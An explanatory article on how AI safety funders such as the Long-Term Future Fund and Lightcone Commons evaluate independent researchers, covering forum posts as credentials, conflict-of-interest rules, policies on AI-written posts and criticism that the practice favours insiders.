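# Forum posts as credentials for AI safety grants, and the criticism that they favour insiders

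## How grantmakers judge applicants without institutional credentials

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A central part of it is AI alignment, which aims to make these systems pursue the goals people intend. Many AI safety researchers work for a university or company. Others are independent researchers, who are self-employed, live on grants and choose their own research agenda. From 2017 until it closed in the summer of 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main funders they could apply to. Donors supported it through EA Funds, a grantmaking body within effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Most of the LTFF's grants were small and went to individuals and young projects, many of them in AI safety.

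An independent researcher often has no supervisor, employer or journal article to point to. Many instead have a public record of posts, comments and other online work that a funder can use to judge them. Much of it is on two linked websites. LessWrong is a public discussion site where a lot of informal alignment research appears, while the Alignment Forum carries only alignment research and restricts who may post. Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind both sites, was also an LTFF fund manager for years. Fund managers, who often worked part-time, evaluated and voted on applications.

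Those managers had to judge many applicants they didn't know. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, 2023) reports that from March 2022 to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million, or $34,600 per grant. Between those two periods, the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, replaced three fixed application rounds a year with applications at any time.

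The fund therefore accepted about 16% of applications in the earlier period and about 30% in the later one, but a stranger's chances did not necessarily double. Zhang, who joined the LTFF as a guest manager in early 2022, warned in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that acceptance rates can easily mislead because the mix of applicants varies so much. Zhang would not have been surprised if managers rejected more than half of all applications at first sight because they saw no plausible way for the project to improve the long-term future. If managers had rejected exactly half of the 878 applications for this reason, the fund would have accepted about 60% of the rest.

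The fund had few managers, and they typically gave it three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs. By 2023, a single manager evaluated most applications, with the chair providing a second look. Zhang thought it right to spend little time on each application, because clearly good and clearly bad ones need little study, and further research on most of the others would only show that they fall slightly above or below the funding threshold. Evidence that a manager can take in within minutes therefore helps an applicant more than evidence that takes a day to check.

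Disagreements within the field made quick judgement harder. John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, called alignment "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers lack shared ways of framing the problem as well as answers to it. Wentworth compared it to the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. LTFF managers could not check whether a proposal applied accepted methods to an accepted problem, as a funder in a settled science can. Wentworth advised applicants to assume that the managers cared more about a plausible path to usefulness than about which side an applicant took in the field's arguments.

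Zhang and Parikh describe how the LTFF scored applications. The fund assigned each one to a manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. By August 2023 it was 2.9, because donations were unusually low and applications had grown in number and quality. The scores were rough, because managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to pass the threshold, and took less care over the number when the answer was obvious.

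Zhang also described the kind of applicant for whom fractions of a point mattered. This is a student about to leave, or just out of, an Ivy League or comparable university, who wants a stipend for independent research. The applicant shows some interest in the field and above-average competence, but the fund's managers do not find the proposal compelling. The median application of this kind scored just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so the fund would probably have funded it in October 2022 but rejected it that December, despite the applicant's elite university. Zhang's opinion would have risen with further signs of dedication, a more substantial track record in the area or signs of exceptional talent, and fallen with evidence of deceit or harmful solo action.

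### Three routes to a grant

Wentworth, an independent researcher who had received several LTFF grants, set out a "rough model" that came from Habryka. By Wentworth's summary, a person who wants a grant for alignment research usually needs one of three things:

1. an application that clearly signals an understanding of the alignment problem and a "non-bullshitted research strategy";
2. a reference, that is, a recommendation from someone whom the fund managers know and trust;
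3. visible online material that sends the same signal as a good application, with LessWrong posts and comments as the central example.

Each of these makes an applicant's plans and skills legible, which is to say that a stranger can check them from the evidence available.

Few applicants convince grantmakers through the application alone. Many write as if to an academic funding body, when Habryka wished they would write as if emailing him an explanation of what they plan to do. Explaining a plan clearly is also hard, even for people who understand the problem and have a real strategy. References come from the existing research community, which newcomers have yet to meet. That leaves online work, which Wentworth called "probably your main path" for anyone new to the field. Posting should also make the other two routes easier over time, because people who post get feedback on how to explain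 their ideas to the kind of person who reads applications, and they slowly get to know others in the field.

Wentworth called his funding advice "inherently speculative and not endorsed by anyone at LTFF". He knew some of the people who made the decisions, but his model is one grantee's summary of one manager's rule of thumb, and it is qualified with "usually". He was writing for people who already have roughly graduate-level technical skills and want to pursue their own agenda, not for people who want money to learn the field.

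The same guide's second test uses two questions from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Neither question is about where an applicant publishes. Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who can clearly answer both get paid, and added that others get grants without such answers. On this view, the scarce thing is a worked-out account of why the research matters, which an applicant can conveniently present on a forum or in the application.

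### What other grantmakers look at

In 2020, before she became chair, Bergal explained why she rejected applications. Apart from obvious misfits, she most often turned down a project because she thought it would not be valuable enough for the long-term future even if the applicant carried it out well. This was because the question seemed unimportant to her, the question was good but the approach was unpromising, or the main bottleneck to solving the problem lay elsewhere. Less often, she lacked strong enough evidence that the applicant would do the work well. For instance, some projects were worth funding only if someone executed them exceptionally, and the applicant had neither a track record in the area nor a reference whose judgement she trusted. In other cases, the applicant's earlier research on similar topics counted against them because it did not seem very good.

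Zhang reported nearly the opposite balance two years later. Among projects that fell within the fund's scope and got serious consideration, most rejections were because of the person or their fit with the project. Zhang conceded that poor vetting by the managers could be part of the reason. The two accounts may differ because most of Zhang's own grants were in forecasting. Good public writing can help an applicant in either case, because it sets out their strategy, which was Bergal's concern, and provides a sample of their work, which Zhang needed to see.

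Bergal did not demand such writing from beginners. A physicist who had read her reasons for rejecting applications later asked how she would judge someone with a doctorate unrelated to AI safety. She replied that she definitely did not expect newcomers to have a track record in the field, and that some of the fund's most valuable grants paid capable people to move into it from other subjects. For applicants with technical doctorates, she considered whether their work and credentials were impressive by the standards of their own discipline, and what their references said. She also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal made sense and to her impression of the person in conversation. Her bar was lower for these career-transition grants than for research proposals from people she already knew, because a newcomer who turned out well might give the field a lifetime of work.

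More recent advice is similar. In September 2024 a forum user who was planning an independent AI safety project asked for tips in the thread *Any tips on applying for EA funding?* (Eevee, 2024). Parikh, who later headed the LTFF, replied with a list of things he appreciates in an application. He likes to see a concrete plan, even a basic one, and any steps the applicant has already taken to test it, such as spending time building skills without a grant. He also likes applicants to explain why a grant would be better than a job, an internship or a training programme, and how the project fits into their longer-term career plans. He suggested applying to several funders, and added that none of this was compulsory.

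Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same thread that applicants should give written evidence that they are good candidates. He would accept "conventional credentials, past projects, references" or anything else that made him think better of the grant. Nanda thought a first independent project was fairly unlikely to produce research that matters. He saw most of its value in what the person learns and in finding out whether the work suits them, so he thought applications should argue for those benefits too.

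Forum posts were therefore never a condition of an LTFF grant. Even in Habryka's model they are one of three substitutes, and neither Parikh nor Nanda mentioned them, though a good series of posts would surely count among Nanda's "past projects". How much they matter depends on what else an applicant has. Applicants could do without them if they had an impressive physics doctorate and a referee the managers trusted. Those with neither had only the application and their public record, and if Habryka was right that few people can make their case in the application, they almost had to post, at least to get a research grant. This reading relies on grantmakers' and one grantee's descriptions of their own process, which are weaker evidence than a count of who got funded and why.

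### Funders in late 2026

The LTFF no longer takes applications. It made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its outgoing head explained that other grantmakers had set up large programmes in the areas where the LTFF had once been almost the only funder, and that he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do. Small, unusual grants had also become a burden, and grants to individuals were among those that caused legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. The managers decided to put about $2.8 million of the remaining money into existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million into a successor.

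That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, led full-time by Lowe Lundin. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), individuals can apply at any time, and grants will typically be below $150,000. Lundin's team argues that the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people but is short of new organisations, so lone researchers are less central to this fund than to the LTFF. The team plans to publish quarterly reports with sample explanations of what it funded and why.

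Grant evaluators are scarce. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. At Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient Giving has since paused its open call in AI governance, partly to free staff to seek out projects. ACX Grants, a smaller programme with a broader scope, had the same problem. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) records 42 awards from 654 applications and includes an apology to people with great ideas whom the evaluators could not examine in enough depth.

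Some funders leave part of the sorting to institutions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. Others accept applications from individuals and ask for little at first. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed in October 2026, invited researchers and writers to send an initial application that should take under an hour. Manifund, a funding website, gives individual "regrantors" their own budgets to spend on projects listed on the site.

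Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, comes closest to continuing the LTFF's old practice, and it imported most of the LTFF's pending applications. Its evaluators, including Habryka and Parikh, each rank projects by priority, and funders choose whose rankings to follow and how far. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and Lightcone Commons had decided the round by November. Individuals can apply. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required parts of the form: what you are working on, what you would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants can structure the first three answers however they like. Published writing is not required, though "who is involved" is an obvious place to link to it.

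Lightcone's staff read each application before the evaluators do and give it ratings of one to five stars, according to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026). They also attach a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a language model wrote the text. Evaluators may then ignore anything outside their expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), welcomed that freedom after serving on a round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an older programme that uses the same ranking method. Each evaluator in that round was supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, and Mowshowitz found it impossible to keep them all in mind.

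Evaluators on the new platform can also recommend money for people who never applied. This gives people without a referee another reason to put their work where an evaluator might find it.

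## How an applicant builds a public record and uses it

Most of *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* is about what to do before applying for a grant. Wentworth advises newcomers to read, choose a strategy, post it and ask for feedback. He had the LTFF in mind, but the advice also applies to Lightcone Commons and other funders whose short forms leave applicants to make their own case.

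### The steps before the application

Wentworth advises newcomers to read first so that they learn which strategies others have tried without success, and enough jargon to explain their own ideas to people in the field. He recommends skimming the main research agendas, then studying those closest to their interests. He also suggests the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher. They are not quite required, but he warns that some people will be surprised to meet an alignment researcher who hasn't read them. Most of this material is on LessWrong, where newcomers can comment with questions, summaries and disagreements, and people often reply. These comments can be the start of a public record, from which a fund manager can see whether an applicant has understood earlier work or is about to repeat a failed approach.

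The next step is to answer the two Hamming questions: what are the field's most important problems, and how will the applicant solve them? Hamming asked a group of chemists at Bell Labs the first question, then which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important. In alignment, a good answer identifies the main obstacles and explains how the proposed work would help to remove one. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field is having no such explanation.

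Wentworth told one reader why this matters so much to funders. He had been comparing notes with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications. They had very different views about what matters most in alignment and expected to rank applications differently. But they thought they would mostly agree on which ones deserved any money, because each would fund a project that made sense on the other's view, even while thinking that view was probably wrong. If so, applications fail mainly when the evaluator can't find any plausible way for the work to be valuable. Wentworth called this speculation, and it depended on money being abundant at the time. The LTFF raised its funding threshold in 2022 and 2023, so a merely plausible case probably counted for less by then.

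An applicant who has answers should post them. Wentworth wants writers to explain their strategy, the intuitions, models and arguments behind it, and why they consider certain problems central. Theorists should sketch possible experiments, and experimenters the theory behind their work. Writers should also describe what success would look like and how people might use the results. Informal arguments are fine, and Wentworth would rather see where an intuition came from than have the writer formalise everything or research every claim in depth. A manager who knows the reasons for a strategy can better guess what the applicant will do if the first attempt fails.

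Wentworth repeatedly asks for examples and wants them at the beginning of a post, before the general explanation. Even readers with a lot of technical training often skip dense mathematics, and their training may be in a different subject from the writer's. An early example also lets a manager who has only a few minutes see whether the writer has something definite in mind.

Posting alone may not bring any feedback. Experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, partly because there are too many to read and partly because explaining a disagreement takes a lot of work. Wentworth says they are much more likely to respond if the writer messages them to ask for feedback. Writers who then revise their strategy in public show a manager how they handle criticism, and the researcher who helped them may later agree to be a reference.

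By this point, applying takes little time. Wentworth spent about a day on each application, largely because he had already explained his ideas in posts, and decisions usually came back in about a month. *Lightcone Commons* plans a round every three months, so its applicants may wait longer, but they can edit their applications at any time after submitting them, which lets them add new posts or results while they wait. Wording may also help. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an anonymous grantmaker on the platform plans to search applications for the phrases "superintelligence risk" and "superintelligence alignment", and expects to read every application that contains them.

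### How long to work before applying

One reader of Wentworth's guide had a bachelor's degree in AI, had just given notice at work and could afford about three years without a job. To find out as quickly as possible whether they were suited to alignment research, they proposed to spend some weeks trying to solve AI safety, write up the results and apply for a grant. They asked how many weeks it would take to bring the chance of a mistaken rejection below 10%, and had 8 in mind.

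Wentworth's main change to the plan was that "writing up your process is more important than writing up your results", which he thought would make a mistaken rejection much less likely. He also thought 8 weeks was a bit short for doing anything at all, because the reader would need time to get going and much of the work would be making their background ideas and approach clear to others. He suggested that 12 to 16 weeks was probably more appropriate for what the reader seemed to want to test.

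His guide contains one reason to put process first. He argues that the arguments someone adds after choosing a strategy do not make it more correct, so what matters is how they chose it. A more practical reason is that even 16 weeks of work will usually produce only a small result, and in a field without shared standards, managers may disagree about whether it matters at all. A grant pays for work the applicant hasn't done yet, and an account of how they chose the problem, what they tried and why they gave up on some of it helps a manager predict how they would spend the money.

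Another commenter suggested a test that takes much less effort. The same reader could skim a range of research agendas and the first pages of some papers, then judge which approach looks most promising and where they could contribute most. The commenter added that someone who sees no difference between the approaches is probably not suited to independent alignment research, because the job requires such judgements every day.

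### Wentworth's and Byrnes's paths

Before Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, he had already written a fair amount on LessWrong and worked on some problems in the theory of agency, which studies what it means for a system to pursue goals. He tried a few things over the following year before settling on alignment and agency, and he got his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his 2018 background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field would need only a few months. But that background was unusually strong. He never went to graduate school, but he says his undergraduate courses closely resembled a doctoral programme.

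Steve Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches AI safety in Boston, took a slower and safer route, which he described in the comments under Wentworth's guide. Around March 2019 he took up alignment as a hobby, alongside a full-time job and children. He began with a talk summarising the field for beginners, which he gave only once because a plan to present it to another group fell through. He then blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and after that blogged about different ideas in his free time for about a year. Around June 2020 he started looking for funding to work independently full-time, because he did not want to move to another city for a job at a research organisation.

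The LTFF rejected him but told him exactly what he was missing if he wanted to reapply. He had little time to follow the advice, so he made only slow progress. Meanwhile, people shared his rejected application, and a few months later a different funder offered him a grant. He kept his ordinary job until the new income arrived, so he never had a gap in employment.

Byrnes's story fits Habryka's three-route model only loosely. A year of blogging did not win him an LTFF grant, and by his account it was the application that people forwarded. His posts may well have helped the other funder decide, but he doesn't say so. He also started without bold answers to the Hamming questions, aiming for minor contributions and hoping eventually to write helpful comments on other people's posts. Wentworth cites him as an example of another way into the field.

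Both men succeeded, and people who posted for a year and then gave up have less reason to tell their story under a guide to getting funded. When LessWrong users later reviewed the guide, one thought it seemed about right but wished that someone who had started independent research by following it would review it.

### How posting can fail

A long public record may not help if it shows reading but no plan. Good summaries of other people's agendas show that the writer has studied the field, but they don't answer the second Hamming question. Wentworth describes a "giant pile" of applications from people who have no model of how their proposal will help. He also distinguishes plans designed to solve the problem from plans designed to look as if they might. He thinks academics are especially prone to the second kind, because many have learned to invent social benefits for their research to win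 grants.

Other writers have a plan that someone has already tried. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, who observed that most people who try to find a new direction end up taking the most obvious one, which everyone else has already taken. An idea that requires only programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone in the field reads is unlikely to be new. Wentworth therefore advises people to use knowledge that others in the field lack. His own work draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

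Original work can also get little response. In the comments under the guide, an independent alignment researcher aged 50, who had never read the Sequences and did not plan to, wrote that it was "somewhat equally valid" to see LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a big tent that welcomes every new idea or as a social media hang-out for researchers who prefer to discuss particular problems in particular styles. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that the field needed more independent researchers with new ideas, but warned them that good ideas may not attract much interest or feedback on the forum and advised them not to tie their self-worth too strongly to it.

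Koen Holtman, a computing scientist who funds his own safety research and may be the same commenter, has suggested how such tastes persist. People who want engagement on a post or citations for a paper do best in areas where others already work. Few people want to work alone, so neglected areas stay neglected. Holtman also sees a filter bubble around interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because the people most excited about it post more. He had heard that some newcomers spend months on original research and then struggle to get their posts promoted from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. He wanted moderators to promote such work almost automatically, whatever they thought of its quality.

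A funder who treated a lack of response to a post as evidence against it would therefore undervalue unusual research, which Wentworth thinks independent researchers are especially well placed to do. Habryka's model does not require this mistake, since its criteria are whether the material shows understanding and a real strategy, with no mention of upvotes.

### Posts written with AI

When Wentworth wrote his guide in 2021, a clear, fluent post was fairly good evidence that its author could think clearly about the subject. Language models have since weakened that evidence, and forums have changed their rules in response.

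By March 2026 LessWrong required authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks that name the model. The rule also covers AI-written text edited by a person and human-written text that a model substantially revised. Authors may use a model for light editing, or to find facts and develop arguments that they then write in their own words. The site automatically rejects posts whose unlabelled text scores too high on its AI detector, even posts by established users.

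Newcomers have less freedom to use AI text. Moderators review their first posts before publication and are unlikely to approve one that consists mostly of AI text, even if it is labelled. An older LessWrong policy page, which now links to the new rules, still forbids first-time writers from using any AI text. Someone starting a public record to win a grant should therefore write the posts themselves. One user objected that restricting AI text makes posting harder for non-native English speakers, who could use a model to translate their ideas.

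The moderators mainly argue that readers care about the thinking behind the words. If a reader asks why an author is so confident about a claim, the author should not have to reply that a model wrote the sentence and that they are not that confident. Funders who judge applicants by their posts also rely on those posts reflecting what the applicants believe.

The boundary is blurry in practice. Nanda told the moderators that he often dictates a rough draft, gives the audio to a model along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. They did not object to the four posts he linked, and their detector would not have flagged any of them. But one moderator had been surprised by how badly people judge whether they stand behind text that a model has edited, and said that even some highly rated users get this wrong.

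The EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, chose a more permissive policy. It requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but leaves readers to decide what to read. Its staff had seen many posts that looked worth reading but turned out to contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas or none.

Some grantmakers now treat signs of AI writing as evidence against an applicant. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, an evaluator of research on AI systems that accept human correction calls "LLM smell" in someone's essays, papers or personal website a red flag. It matters less in code, especially in working prototypes. The evaluator spends significant time only on applications that might be either very promising or an attempt to trick them. If they still can't tell which, they probably shouldn't fund the project, though they may pass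 it on to people with better judgement.

Another grantmaker, answering a question on the EA Forum, preferred applications that people had written themselves. When a language model has written the whole text, it can be hard to tell whether the ideas and reasoning are the applicant's own, and a grantmaker has to judge the applicant's abilities as well as the project. This grantmaker also tends to talk to applicants and look at their other work. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an anonymous grantmaker reports having at least a short call with most of the people they fund. They have generally preferred people they had seen "doing good things in the wild" to people with good applications, and they are keen on applicants who built something useful before asking for money.

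## How to tell whether the practice favours insiders

Critics who say that AI safety funders favour insiders may mean that fund managers give money to people they know, that managers prefer people who write the way the community writes, or that people outside the community can't find out what managers want. Any one of these could be true of a fund without the others being true.

To detect favouritism towards acquaintances, evaluators would have to compare acceptance rates for connected and unconnected applicants with equally good proposals, or compare how their grants turned out. If managers held strangers to a higher standard, strangers who barely won a grant should do better work than acquaintances who barely won one. To detect a preference for the community's style, evaluators could score the same research plan written once as a forum post and once as an academic proposal. If outsiders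 can learn the criteria, a person with only the fund's public documents should predict its decisions about as well as someone who knows the managers.

Nobody seems to have published such comparisons for the LTFF. The record is mostly grant write-ups and arguments between fund managers and critics in comment threads.

### Personal connections

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* payout report lists 21 grantees, who received $875,150 in total. The fund had almost 100 applications, and a reader on the EA Forum asked Habryka why he had turned the others down. He replied that some plans seemed good, but he didn't have time to assess the applicants behind them. He thought this was probably why the grants were skewed towards people the team had dealt with before. A commenter found that understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where "happening to live near or otherwise know a grantmaker"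 was not a key part of getting a grant.

Habryka answered that he had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written up. But second-degree connections mattered a lot, and so did good judgement in public discussions on sites such as LessWrong. One applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Habryka knew only from one email chain. Habryka gave the referral some weight because Cowen had written a lot of valuable things online and ran his own grant programme.

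The figure of 6 in 14 is weak evidence without the matching figure for rejected applicants. If Habryka had also interacted with more than half of them, knowing him was no advantage. His explanation of the skew is better evidence, because he was conceding a point against his own fund. He estimated that assessing a stranger with a demanding project took at least 5 extra hours, and often 10, for interviews, testimonials and so on. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. An anonymous process would have added 250 to 500 hours to the round.

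Commenters thought the fund should find the time, since it was distributing nearly $1 million. Habryka agreed that the field needed more evaluators, but said that very few people with a record of good judgement were available. The fund had also picked managers whose networks did not overlap, so that more people would have a connection to one of them, but this did not help people who had no connections.

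If lack of time caused the skew, more staff should reduce it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* has a full-time team, so its grants should go less often to people the team already knows. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, some former LTFF managers plan to continue part-time through Lightcone Commons and another fund, and they may have the same trouble assessing applicants they don't know.

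The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) disclosed several close ties when it explained its 13 grants of August 2019. Alex Zhu, one of the managers, wrote up four of the grants, three of which went to people Zhu knew personally or to their projects. One grantee was living with Zhu at the time and doing odd jobs, another was a friend and former housemate who ran a company, and the third had been a friend since university. Habryka added his own assessment for the grantee who was living with Zhu. The managers recorded possible conflicts of interest in a shared spreadsheet and decided together whether a colleague should abstain. Any of them could veto a grant.

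A manager later drafted a written policy and asked the EA Forum for comments. The draft acknowledged that a significant fraction of grants would go to people or organisations the managers had a past relationship with. Managers would have to abstain if the applicant was a close relative, or a romantic or sexual partner from the past year. Managers who shared a home with an applicant could still vote, but would have to disclose the living arrangement publicly if the grant went ahead. Managers would also have to disclose close friendships (for example, spending about four hours a month together), but not ordinary ones.

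Some commenters found this too lax. One thought managers should abstain when the applicant was a close friend or active collaborator, and another pointed out that a manager who abstained could still tell colleagues what they knew. The drafter replied that people who abstain tend to stop arguing for the grant. Usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were the most likely to know the applicant.

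Such rules limit the favours a manager can do for a friend, but they don't give managers the extra time needed to assess a stranger, so managers could follow them perfectly and still fund mostly people already familiar to them.

Private knowledge also helps managers to avoid bad grants. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes anonymised projects that sounded promising but that a funder had turned down. One academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was common there. Other applicants had produced mediocre results with an earlier research grant, or no results and no explanation. In other cases Zhang looked into rumours and found serious problems, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Other funders later paid for many of these projects, and some donors did so because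 they assumed the LTFF would have funded them. Zhang concluded that if a well-known project still has no money, there is a decent chance that earlier funders saw it and had a good reason to refuse.

Zhang also included an example of a mistake. Minor warning signs had prompted an investigation, but another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Zhang chose the examples partly to illustrate risks, so we can't use them to estimate how often private information leads funders to reject someone wrongly.

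A commenter called Yellow objected to funders passing judgements around a "whisper network" instead of forming their own. Zhang thought funders should share expert opinions on unfamiliar subjects and evidence about applicants' character, but not their verdicts on public work that others could read for themselves. Under that rule, public work gives applicants some protection, because each new funder is supposed to judge it afresh.

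Outsiders can rarely check complaints of favouritism. A commenter with experience in airborne disease wrote that effective altruists tended to fund friends, or friends of friends, instead of seeking out the main experts. Someone from the LTFF asked for examples, and the commenter offered to discuss them privately. Some grants are also not public. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52 of 327 grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant.

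### The community's way of writing

After the August 2019 grants, a commenter noticed that most people who had received LTFF money for independent AI safety research that year had little or no online presence. The commenter could think of only two exceptions, Alex Turner and David Manheim. The commenter would have been most excited to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five, including Wentworth and Byrnes. The commenter suggested that perhaps forum writers weren't applying, or the people funded were better or had stronger credentials. The commenter also suggested that fund managers might have been more receptive to people they met offline, or might not have followed online discussions closely.

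A fund manager replied that few active forum writers had applied, and that their applications were usually exciting. Some of the grantees had come through Zhu, who had networked a lot with people interested in alignment. One of the five named writers had applied once, without much effort and before publishing any posts. This writer knew few researchers and so had no references, and guessed that people who post online may be more isolated than others, because people with colleagues would get feedback from them instead.

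This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the LTFF mainly rewarded forum writing, since most of these grants went to people who barely posted, even with Habryka as a manager. The thread fits the complaint about connections better, because some of the grantees came through a manager's networking. A fund that answered the complaint about forum writing by giving less weight to public posts might well rely more on personal contacts, since a manager who can read two years of someone's posts has less need of a mutual friend's opinion.

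Manheim's grant shows how much public writing could matter. He asked for money to study how governments and companies might respond to risks from advanced AI. Habryka was not excited about the project and doubted much of the academic work on international relations, but he recommended $30,000 because he trusted Manheim's judgement and valued how openly Manheim shared his thinking online. Without that public writing, Habryka probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, and he would have hesitated to fund Manheim again if it stopped.

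But Manheim already had ties to the community. He worked with biosecurity teams that Habryka respected, and had turned an alignment researcher's very terse post into a joint paper. He had to know the forum well enough to see that the post deserved one. Public writing can thus help people without connections and still favour those who already know what the forum's readers care about and how they argue.

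In the same thread, Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought this preference was real and expected Habryka to be more enthusiastic about people who liked to use LessWrong than about equally good researchers who didn't. Kulveit added that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing there, and that people who went to private research retreats or visited research institutes were better on average than those who posted. The forum was at least open to newcomers, and one commenter pointed out in reply that the private discussions were hard to join without an invitation, money for travel or the right qualifications.

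The August write-ups also show Habryka's tastes. The largest grant, $75,080, went to Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge. Habryka called her blog one of his main reasons for excitement about the grant. He was less keen on her academic papers, partly because they drew on bioethics, which he considered a badly broken field. He wrote that if he had decided alone, the fund might not have made this grant or two others, including one for a professor's campaign against publication bias in science. Other managers liked them more. Colleagues with different tastes therefore limited the influence of one manager's preferences, but this safeguard probably weakened once a single manager evaluated most applications.

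Manheim himself later urged alignment researchers to write more for academic readers. He thought many of them wrote poor forum posts that, with a little more effort, could be clear enough for machine learning researchers to use too. He warned that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when academic reviewers would quickly see that their work isn't fully thought through or repeats research they haven't heard of. Researchers also publish too little because the burden falls on them while most of the benefit goes to others.

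An alignment researcher who worked on neuroscience disagreed, arguing that for some projects, getting a paper into a machine learning conference could halve the amount of research a person did or push them towards a different topic. In the researcher's view, anyone able to write such a paper could explain the same ideas in a blog post, without forum jargon, in far less time. The researcher regularly emailed neuroscientists about their work, and was confident that many more of them knew the ideas as a result than if the same time had gone into journal articles. Manheim replied that few people were so proactive, and that newcomers with no doctorate struggle to be taken seriously without a more legible record. Both saw merit in posting academic-style papers online without peer review as a compromise.

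The neuroscience researcher wondered whether Manheim's real concern was that someone who gets all their money and status from people worried about AI risk may have no reason to explain their results to anyone else. Funders who treat forum posts as a main credential would give such a person even less reason to do so. They might also miss useful knowledge. Another participant complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields" on the forum.

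### Unwritten criteria

Jason Green-Lowe argued in detail in 2025 that applicants can't learn what AI safety funders want. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that shut down after several funders, including the LTFF, turned it down. The LTFF sent a standard rejection that gave no reasons.

Green-Lowe had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Each used a written rubric that set a number of points for each criterion. For instance, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't measure, and the final scores were public.

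Green-Lowe found nothing like this at the AI safety funders. In his view, the LTFF's scores only turned an overall impression into a number. One fund manager told him that the fund had no formal criteria and deliberately included people with different principles. The manager's own principles were spread across many comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and would be "kind of a pain to stitch together". Green-Lowe pointed out that applicants would have an even harder time, because they didn't know which manager would read their application.

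Regular forum readers have an advantage here because they may have already seen many of those comments. But the comments are public, and a determined outsider can find them. Green-Lowe also credited the LTFF for publishing sample lists of grants it would make at different budgets.

An earlier dispute supports his point about individual managers. In 2022 a former LTFF grantee complained that the fund seemed to invite policy projects while holding them to a higher standard than other work, and asked it to say so on its website. Habryka replied that he was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work. A colleague added that Habryka's style of questioning was fairly particular to him and not standard for policy applicants. So the same proposal could draw quite different objections depending on which manager read it.

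Funders' main defence is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. A grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders counted an advocacy group's meetings with Congress, the group might arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Habryka had a similar worry in 2019 about a productivity coach who had published around 60 testimonials. Habryka learned little from them because none contained anything negative. He preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to send the fund their opinions anonymously.

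Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total roughly matched what it wanted. He thought cheating on a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant would rarely be worth the effort. He compared rubrics to food safety checklists, since a restaurant that sweeps its floor to pass an inspection still has a clean floor. Evaluators could also overrule the score if they explained why.

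The comparison works when funders know what a good result looks like. Green-Lowe argued that they often don't in AI governance, where it is unclear what it would mean for a research paper to succeed. Much alignment research has the same problem. A rubric could show applicants how much a reference counts compared with a good plan, and help managers notice when they treat similar people differently, though it couldn't settle which research agenda is right. Applicants can game unwritten criteria too. Wentworth's advice gave newcomers a reason to write posts aimed at the managers.

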